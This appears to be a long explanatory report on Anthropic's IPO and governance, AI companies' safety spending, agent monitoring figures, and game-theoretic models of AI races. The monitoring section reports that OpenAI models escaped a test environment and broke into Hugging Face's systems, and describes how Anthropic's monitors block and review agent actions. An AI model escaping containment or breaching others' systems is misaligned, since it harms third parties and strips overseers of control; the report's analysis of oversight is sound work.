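The estimate of up to $807 billion came a month later from the financial news site MarketWatch. Anthropic had blacked out the total in the first public version of its prospectus, so MarketWatch added up the separate arrangements. IBTimes UK explains that the sum mixes firm commitments with money Anthropic might spend, under contracts with different terms. Some deals had also grown, such as the agreements with SpaceX, which had risen from $84.5 billion to as much as $120.5 billion.

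Other counts fall in between because they include different commitments. *Fortune* counted $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. *Fortune* started with $417 billion of agreements and added $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031.

Anthropic's updated prospectus has since superseded all these estimates, with a total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases as of 30 September. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, and mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of deals without fixed dollar amounts. Altogether, Anthropic may pay more than $1 trillion. The 80% figure applies only to the September draft, not to the new total.

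### What a public benefit corporation must do

Shareholders who want quick profits could press a company to cut safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to make such pressure easier to resist. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

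Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports his view that the public benefit form exists to avoid this situation. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors can turn down a profitable release without breaching their duty.

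The directors can also approve it. They must by law weigh the public's interests, but they have wide freedom to decide how to measure those interests and how much weight to give them. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone who fears harm from a new model has no such right unless they own shares. Even if a shareholder sued, a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess the directors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is little experience to go on, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

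### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to use it, so on those matters four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. The share pays them nothing, and a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep their say, according to Mint. The arrangement makes a hostile takeover practically impossible, and investors who dislike a safety decision can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

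Founder control protects safety work from impatient investors only while the founders care more about it than the investors do, because the founders can use the same power to put profit first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* cites Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes, as a warning. At Meta's annual meetings, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

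A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and can remove four of the seven directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei or order Anthropic to hold back a model. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would first have to learn of the danger, then persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them, and those directors would have to outvote the others. This could take too long if the release was days away.

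The public also can't check exactly how secure the trust's position is. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written shortly before the listing, that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When the post was written, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, and Amodei could break a tied vote. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and also thinks the trust looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than one for AI safety. The trust could become more powerful once enough founders have left.

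Anthropic's suppliers also have influence over it, through sales and financing. Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. But 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in stages as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Amazon can't order Anthropic to release a model sooner, but the financing terms reward Anthropic for expanding.

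### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled its business. The directors had no duty to increase profits. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, as did much of the staff, many of whom owned valuable shares. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company running without its staff and investors.

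In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's announcement, the foundation held about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. New share sales can reduce the foundation's stake, but its control comes mainly from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee at the foundation can require the company to take precautions and can stop a release. Formally, this power is stronger than any held by Anthropic's trust, because the committee can act on a particular model without first replacing directors.

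It is less clear that the committee would use this power. At the start, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was hardly an independent check. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it has a reason to want the company to grow. If the committee stopped an important release, staff and investors could revolt, as they did against the board in 2023. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic, where it is uncertain who can actually refuse when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission.

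### Google and Meta

Google and Meta depend less on investors to fund their next models, because their advertising profits cover their expenses even if an AI product is late. This probably made it easier for Meta to delay Muse. But the same profits also let a company keep building after outside investors would have lost patience, so the money can fund faster development as easily as more careful development.

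Neither Alphabet nor Meta is a public benefit corporation, and neither has an outside trust that elects its directors. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it had no legal force. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes at Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. All three could accept lower profits for safety without risking that control. The public has to rely on them to choose this, with even less legal backing than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

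### How investors reacted to a delay

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic later sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed on 10 November. Investors were clearly willing to buy, but nobody knows whether they would have paid more for an ordinary company with the same revenue.

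An apparently more direct test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise might seem to show that investors reward caution.

But other AI shares also rose that day, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes Anthropic's gain to this rebound. Anthropic's shares had fallen 26.5% in their first four days of trading and had already begun to recover. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions other good news, including an analyst's estimate of rapidly growing revenue and Anthropic's addition to a widely used share index, which obliges some funds to buy the stock. It lists the delay as bad news. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a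 German market report, says that shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12% on the same day, and concludes that nobody can prove the announcement caused Anthropic's rise.

Economists usually handle this problem by estimating how a share normally moves with the market, then checking whether it moved differently on the day of the news. They prefer to use months of prices for the estimate, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six trading days, during which the price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10.

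The direct cost of the delay was also too small to show up in such a volatile price. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic earns about $8 billion in six weeks. Losing all of that would have been a loss of less than 1% of the company's value, which is at least $1.2 trillion. Investors would have had more reason to worry if they had expected Anthropic to lose its place among the leaders because of the delay. The rise in price is some evidence that few of them expected this, but it can't show how they would react to a delay of six months, or to one that let OpenAI pull ahead.

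## How much the companies spend on safety

Anthropic told investors how much compute it had committed to buy, to the nearest $100 million, but not how much it spends on safety. Outsiders have to infer this from shares of compute, staff numbers, lists of publications and grades from independent experts. These are measures of different things, so the same percentage can represent very different amounts of work.

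### Anthropic's share of research compute

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026 to show the public how quickly AI was developing inside the company. From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

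Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which news outlets interpret differently. Soni, writing for Reuters, describes it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out. Infobae, Business Today and a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), read it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead says that 12% of all research compute went to AI-driven research, whether or not it concerned safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes more loosely that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

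Soni's reading is probably right. Soni, Infobae and 凤凰网 all published this reading within a day of the announcement, while the EconoTimes article appeared more than five weeks later. Ghaffary's version also fits Soni's reading better, since it links the difference between the two numbers to the type of research.

On that reading, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of one half is 6% of the whole. Safety's share of the remaining research compute must have been below 6%. Large training runs may explain this lower share, since they use a lot of compute and are mainly meant to make models more capable.

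Anthropic calls its figures conservative. 凤凰网 reports that they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which check for misuse while customers use a model. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute does not prove a small effort. For example, an alignment researcher might spend a month thinking about an experiment that runs overnight on a few chips.

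The 6% is also a share of research compute only. Anthropic uses other chips to serve its customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute in the first half of 2026. If the July share was typical, safety research used about 4% of the company's total compute.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the safety share it reported was typical. A company would report a lower share in the middle of a large training run than a month later, when it was testing the finished model. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures like this one, and averaging regular figures would smooth out such swings. Business Today reports that Anthropic also wants other companies to publish comparable numbers, though the industry has no standard method for producing them.

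### Deciding what counts as safety work

The hardest part of any such method is classifying work that serves both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions faithfully. According to Soni, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week:

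- 4 units on work that only makes models safer
- 2 units on work that mainly makes them safer but also slightly more capable
- 9 units on work that does both equally
- 85 units on work that mainly or only makes them more capable

Under the rule Soni describes, the company's safety share is 6%. With its chips doing the same work, the share would be 4% if the company counted only work with no benefit to capability, and 15% if it counted everything that was at least half about safety.

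A limit on capabilities research means little unless everyone agrees what it covers, so researchers who want to slow AI development have had to address this problem in detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses the strictest rule, which counts compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They reject the simplest robust definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, partly because companies under a limit should still be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety. Their definition therefore exempts some narrowly defined safety activities, though they would drop the exemption if it proved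 too hard to judge.

Strict rules about what counts as safety research are suitable for slowing AI down, because without them a company could evade the limit by relabeling its capabilities research as safety. They are less suitable for measuring how hard a company works on safety. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which makes sense for restricting large training runs. But much safety research needs little compute, so a measure built this way would miss much of it.

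Dean and Larsen also explain how outsiders could check a company's figures. The company would log every computing job, including the chip-hours it used, the person or agent that started it, and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and then sort the jobs into categories with the help of AI. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An auditor would verify the result. The random sample seems especially useful because other researchers could see whether the projects looked like safety work.

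Their illustration of such a disclosure uses invented numbers: 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to safeguard classifiers, with most of the rest serving customers or idle. The other research is about 6% of all research compute, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety. Adding the classifiers would double the total for safety. A real company's classifiers might use far more or far less compute, but a figure that leaves them out could clearly understate what the company spends on safety.

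Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in their example. If they mean six percentage points of all compute, the error would be too large to tell a safety share of 4% from one of 8%.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

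In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had just disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Later press reports, citing people who had worked on the team or closely with it, put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

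OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. That is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company acquires more compute. If a company with 100,000 chips made such a promise and had a million chips a few years later, the 20,000 promised chips would be only 2% of its total. OpenAI also gave no public timetable, so it could have technically kept its promise by delivering most of the compute in the fourth year.

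Neither point fully excuses OpenAI. Growth alone could have turned 20% into 2% only if the company's compute had grown at least tenfold in under a year. A plan to deliver the compute later would not have helped, because the team no longer existed. The refused requests are stronger evidence than the percentages, because they suggest the team could have used more chips at the time and the company preferred to use them elsewhere.

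A more useful promise would specify which compute it covers and when the team will get it. Anthropic's disclosure is clearer about which compute it covers, but it describes what the company did in one week and doesn't commit the company to anything.

### The cost of monitoring AI agents

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest AI work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI announced the figure in August 2026, together with a two-week halt to some of its training, and said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

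The 20% overhead is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI spends 20% of its research compute on safety. If the monitored work took 30 of every 100 units of research compute, monitoring would add 6 units, or a little under 6% of the new total of 106. If the system covered all research, it would add 20 units to every 100 and take about 17% of the new total. Outsiders can't calculate the actual share without knowing how much work the system covers.

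The figure also measures a different activity from Anthropic's 6%. Anthropic's share goes mostly to research on how models behave and how to make them safer, while OpenAI's overhead goes to running an existing safeguard, the monitoring of its agents. A company could do either without the other.

Still, a 20% overhead is a lot to spend on work that customers never see. But OpenAI had particular reasons to spend it. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and another such breach could bring lawsuits and new laws. The spending is therefore evidence that OpenAI responds to a danger it has already experienced, but weaker evidence that it would spend as much to prevent a new one.

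Anthropic has published much more about how its monitoring works than about what it costs. In August, about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. One system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority.

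People therefore look at only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. That may be enough if automated checks sort the rest well, but these numbers don't measure how well they do. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior. Spending more on chips would not solve this problem if the company lacked people to investigate the difficult cases.

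### A rough estimate in dollars

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the 6% in dollars. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use of Claude. Six per cent of that is about $360 million, or a little over $700 million a year at the same pace.

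The estimate could be too high because the $5.93 billion includes all of the company's internal use of Claude, some of which may have been unrelated to research. It could be too low because it leaves out safety classifiers, mixed-purpose work and the security of the model weights. It also leaves out pay, which is a serious omission because good researchers are expensive.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. The 6% comes from a week in July, after the half-year had ended. It is also a share of the compute Anthropic used, which may differ from the share of spending because a dollar buys different amounts of compute on different chips. If safety's true share of the spending was 3%, the estimate falls to about $180 million, and if it was 12%, it rises to about $710 million. We can conclude from the estimate that Anthropic spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year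 on compute for safety research, but not whether it spends more than it did last year.

For comparison, Tom's Hardware's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $3.1 billion on partner fees and marketing in the same six months. Free access to Claude may also have cost more than the compute for safety research.

The price of the chips also understates what Anthropic gives up. The company says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the chips that ran safety experiments could have served paying customers instead. In the first half of the year, it took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving them. At that rate, $360 million of compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because additional customers would probably pay less and some of the money would go to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Still, a manager who has to find chips for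 a safety team will give this lost revenue more weight than the purchase price. The same is true of chips for capabilities research, but that research promises a better product.

Spending on safety can grow rapidly even if its share of compute spending stays constant. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. If safety's share had been 6% throughout, spending on safety compute would have grown from about $70 million to $360 million. Safety researchers could then have run many more experiments, though they would also have had more powerful models to understand. Only repeated measurements could show whether the share stayed the same.

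Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention safety spending, and the omission is hard to interpret. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look normal to investors. If so, the figure it gave the public in September may be more informative than what it told investors in October.

### Staff and publications

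Some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips, as Business Today notes in its account of Anthropic's disclosure. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research compute and $500 million on researchers. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the staff budget, it gets $160 million out of $1.5 billion, or nearly 11%. Measuring only compute would miss more than 60% of the safety spending.

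Public headcounts of safety staff are incomplete and often come from former employees. In August 2024 *Fortune* published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and that about 16 remained. His count is useful evidence that this group shrank, but it excludes staff who work on other kinds of safety, such as filters against misuse. A company can also move people between teams without changing what they do, and a researcher on a capabilities team may spend half the week on safety.

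In the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a set of company grades, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, now part of SpaceX. It describes safety work at Alibaba's cloud business as split between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Neither description includes a budget.

Publications are easier to count because companies put them online. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, from periods ending in 2025. A Google AI model read only the titles and estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety research changed over time.

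Anthropic's share of safety publications fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. By the end, someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their publications might have ranked them equally, which is surprising given Anthropic's reputation.

The trends are weaker evidence about spending than they appear. OpenAI's 59 posts are spread over ten years, so in an average year a single post moves its safety share by about 17 percentage points. Rounding adds to the problem, because a paper that the model rates 60% likely to be about safety counts fully and one rated 40% likely does not count at all. A title can also be misleading about what a paper contains.

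The lists also differ in what they include. Google DeepMind's index includes ordinary research papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to post on their websites. The analysis therefore treats DeepMind's share as a better guide to how its researchers spend their time. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company published more announcements about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, with no change in its safety research. The analysis acknowledges this possibility and says its biggest flaw is that it gives unequal publications equal weight.

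The number of papers a company publishes also depends on whether it lets its researchers publish. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind who know the analysis's author said they had difficulty getting resources and approval to publish. Counting papers therefore understates the work of a company that keeps its safety research secret. The lower count is fair in one respect, because other companies can't use unpublished research.

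### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies than any of the spending figures. For the summer edition, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

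The overall scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Existential safety, one of the six areas, covers work on the danger that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

| Company | Based or owned in | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
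| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the winter edition, but it was only 0.02 points short of another C+. The difference between Anthropic and Meta is far too large to be explained by rounding.

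A company's country is a poor guide to its grade. The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, but xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The only European company came last, although the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

All five companies that answered the survey finished above all four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to cooperate, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it gives reviewers more evidence and because taking part is itself one of the indicators. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company that did excellent safety work in secret would score badly. That is reasonable for judging whether the public can trust the company, but unhelpful for estimating what it spends.

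The Chinese companies do better in "current harms", the area that includes tests of the models themselves. Four of its nine indicators use results from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this area, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The other indicators cover topics such as privacy and military use, so the grades don't measure model safety alone. Still, they suggest that part of the overall gap between American and Chinese companies comes from what the companies publish about themselves.

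The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. It notes that neither company has published a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity". A precaution that the law requires may protect the public just as well as one the company chose, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without the law.

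Only two indicators come close to measuring spending on research. One covers a company's own technical safety research, and the other covers its support for safety research elsewhere. A company could double its research budget and barely change its grade. The reviewers also question whether some of the research would prevent a disaster even if it succeeded. For instance, interpretability might reveal that a model is deceiving people, but the Index says that "detection is not prevention". Anthropic counts interpretability towards its 6%.

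Several of the reviewers have long warned about catastrophic risk, and a different panel might give higher grades for the same evidence. But strict standards would lower every company's score, so they would not explain why Anthropic finished so far ahead of xAI.

### How much would be enough

These figures don't show whether a company spends too little, because that depends on how much it should spend. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of the $5.93 billion would have been almost $2 billion in half a year, more than five times the rough estimate of what it spent on safety compute.

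That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. The proposal covers whole budgets, including staff pay, and "ethical use" includes work on issues such as fairness that Anthropic may not have counted. Counting mixed-purpose work differently would narrow the gap further, but in the invented example above, even the most generous rule raised the share only from 6% to 15%. Anthropic probably spends well below a third by any reasonable definition.

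The proposed third is a judgement about priorities and is unlikely to be exactly right for every company. A company whose models can break into computer networks has more risk to manage than one whose models can write only simple text.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones based his answer on how much people's everyday decisions suggest they value their own survival. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

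Spending on AI safety may not remove the whole risk, or any of it. Jones therefore assumes that money reduces the chance of catastrophe with diminishing returns, and he varies how effective it is. In simplified form, society should keep spending as long as

−δ′(x) × V > 1

Here x is the amount spent, δ(x) is the chance of catastrophe that remains, and V is the dollar value of everyone's survival. The expression −δ′(x) is how much the next dollar reduces that chance. Spending should stop when the risk reduction from another dollar is worth less than a dollar.

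V is $3.4 quadrillion, at $10 million per life for about 340 million Americans. Spending $300 billion, roughly 1% of the country's annual output, would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 11,000. This multiplication becomes inaccurate for very large sums because people value each dollar more as they have fewer left, an effect that Jones's model includes.

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he examines, even if people give no weight to future generations. That is more than 400 times Anthropic's estimated annual spending on safety compute. The amount would cover everything a country does about the risk, including public research, so no single company should be expected to pay it. But the total would still fall far short if every frontier company spent several times as much as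 Anthropic.

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is without further effort and how far spending can reduce that risk, both of which are uncertain. If the risk is tiny or research can't reduce it, the best amount to spend falls towards zero. Jones chose ranges for both numbers, since nobody can yet measure how much safety an extra billion dollars would buy.

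## How rivalry changes the amount of safety: models and experiments

Nobody can watch the same AI company with and without competitors, so spending figures can't show whether rivalry makes companies less careful. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of a race, run experiments in which people or AI models play it as a game, and studied other industries where some firms face more competitors than others.

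### A race that the fastest team wins

Much of this work builds on a short model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that it can't change during the race, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

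c − s

The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish building their AI.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also high when the winner takes nearly the whole market, even if the teams don't dislike each other.

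Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities. Only the two most capable matter, the leader and the runner-up. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and the leader's safety s. The runner-up can win only by making up the gap, which means choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

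s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the most safety it can have while still winning, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only with safety below 0.1, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

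Capability and safety are on the same scale, so the lead can also be expressed as time. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.1 is one month and a lead of 0.3 is three months. A leader who is one month ahead takes two months of precautions, and a leader who is three months ahead takes six.

Both teams would prefer a safer race. If both took every precaution in the first example, the leader would still win, and its result would be worth 1 instead of 0.2. The runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. But the runner-up could then cut its safety to just under 0.9 and win, which would be worth almost 0.9. The leader would respond with a small cut, and the two would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.2. At that point, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

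Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 if enmity is 1, and complete if enmity is 0.1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest reducing enmity by sharing the prize. If every team promises to give half of its winnings to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profits, losing is half as bad. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a lead of 0.1 allows safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The gain is smaller if the teams value the causes somewhat less than their own profits. Even the winner benefits, because the added safety makes it more likely to have a prize to share. However, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

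### More teams and more information

The model also covers races in which teams know less. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
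| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the capability gap between the top two, which averages a third of the scale with two teams and a sixth with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions in deciding who wins. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

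More surprisingly, every one of these races is safer when the teams don't know how close it is. Two teams that know they are almost level know that a small cut in safety will decide the winner. Without that knowledge, the same cut is a worse bet, because it may raise the chance of disaster without changing who wins.

AI companies can't stay ignorant of their rivals' progress, because each new release shows roughly how far a company has got. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know, and point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between real companies, or how much speed they gain by skipping precautions, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the danger of a race than for estimating how dangerous a particular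 race is.

### When companies would keep an agreement

Askell and colleagues ask when two companies would both choose to be careful. An invented example shows how their reasoning works. The numbers are what one company earns, depending on what it and its rival do:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 4 |

If p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, it should be careful only if

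p × 10 + (1 − p) × 2 > p × 12 + (1 − p) × 4

This is never true, because carelessness earns 2 more whatever the rival does. Both companies are therefore careless and earn 4, when they could have earned 10. The paper names five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably be careful (a higher p).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (more than 10).
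- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't (more than 2).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival (less than 12).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both are careless (less than 4).

Trust comes first on the list, but in this example even complete trust would not be enough unless the payoffs also changed. Suppose a regulator fines any company that exploits a careful rival, which reduces the payoff for doing so from 12 to 8. A company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If customers also reward a company for being careful when its rival is not, so that it earns 3 instead of 2, that likelihood only has to be more than a third.

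Companies that compete repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, because a rival can punish carelessness in the next round. This probably helps in AI, where the same few companies release new models several times a year. But the threat won't deter a company that expects to win so decisively that its rivals never catch up. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round.

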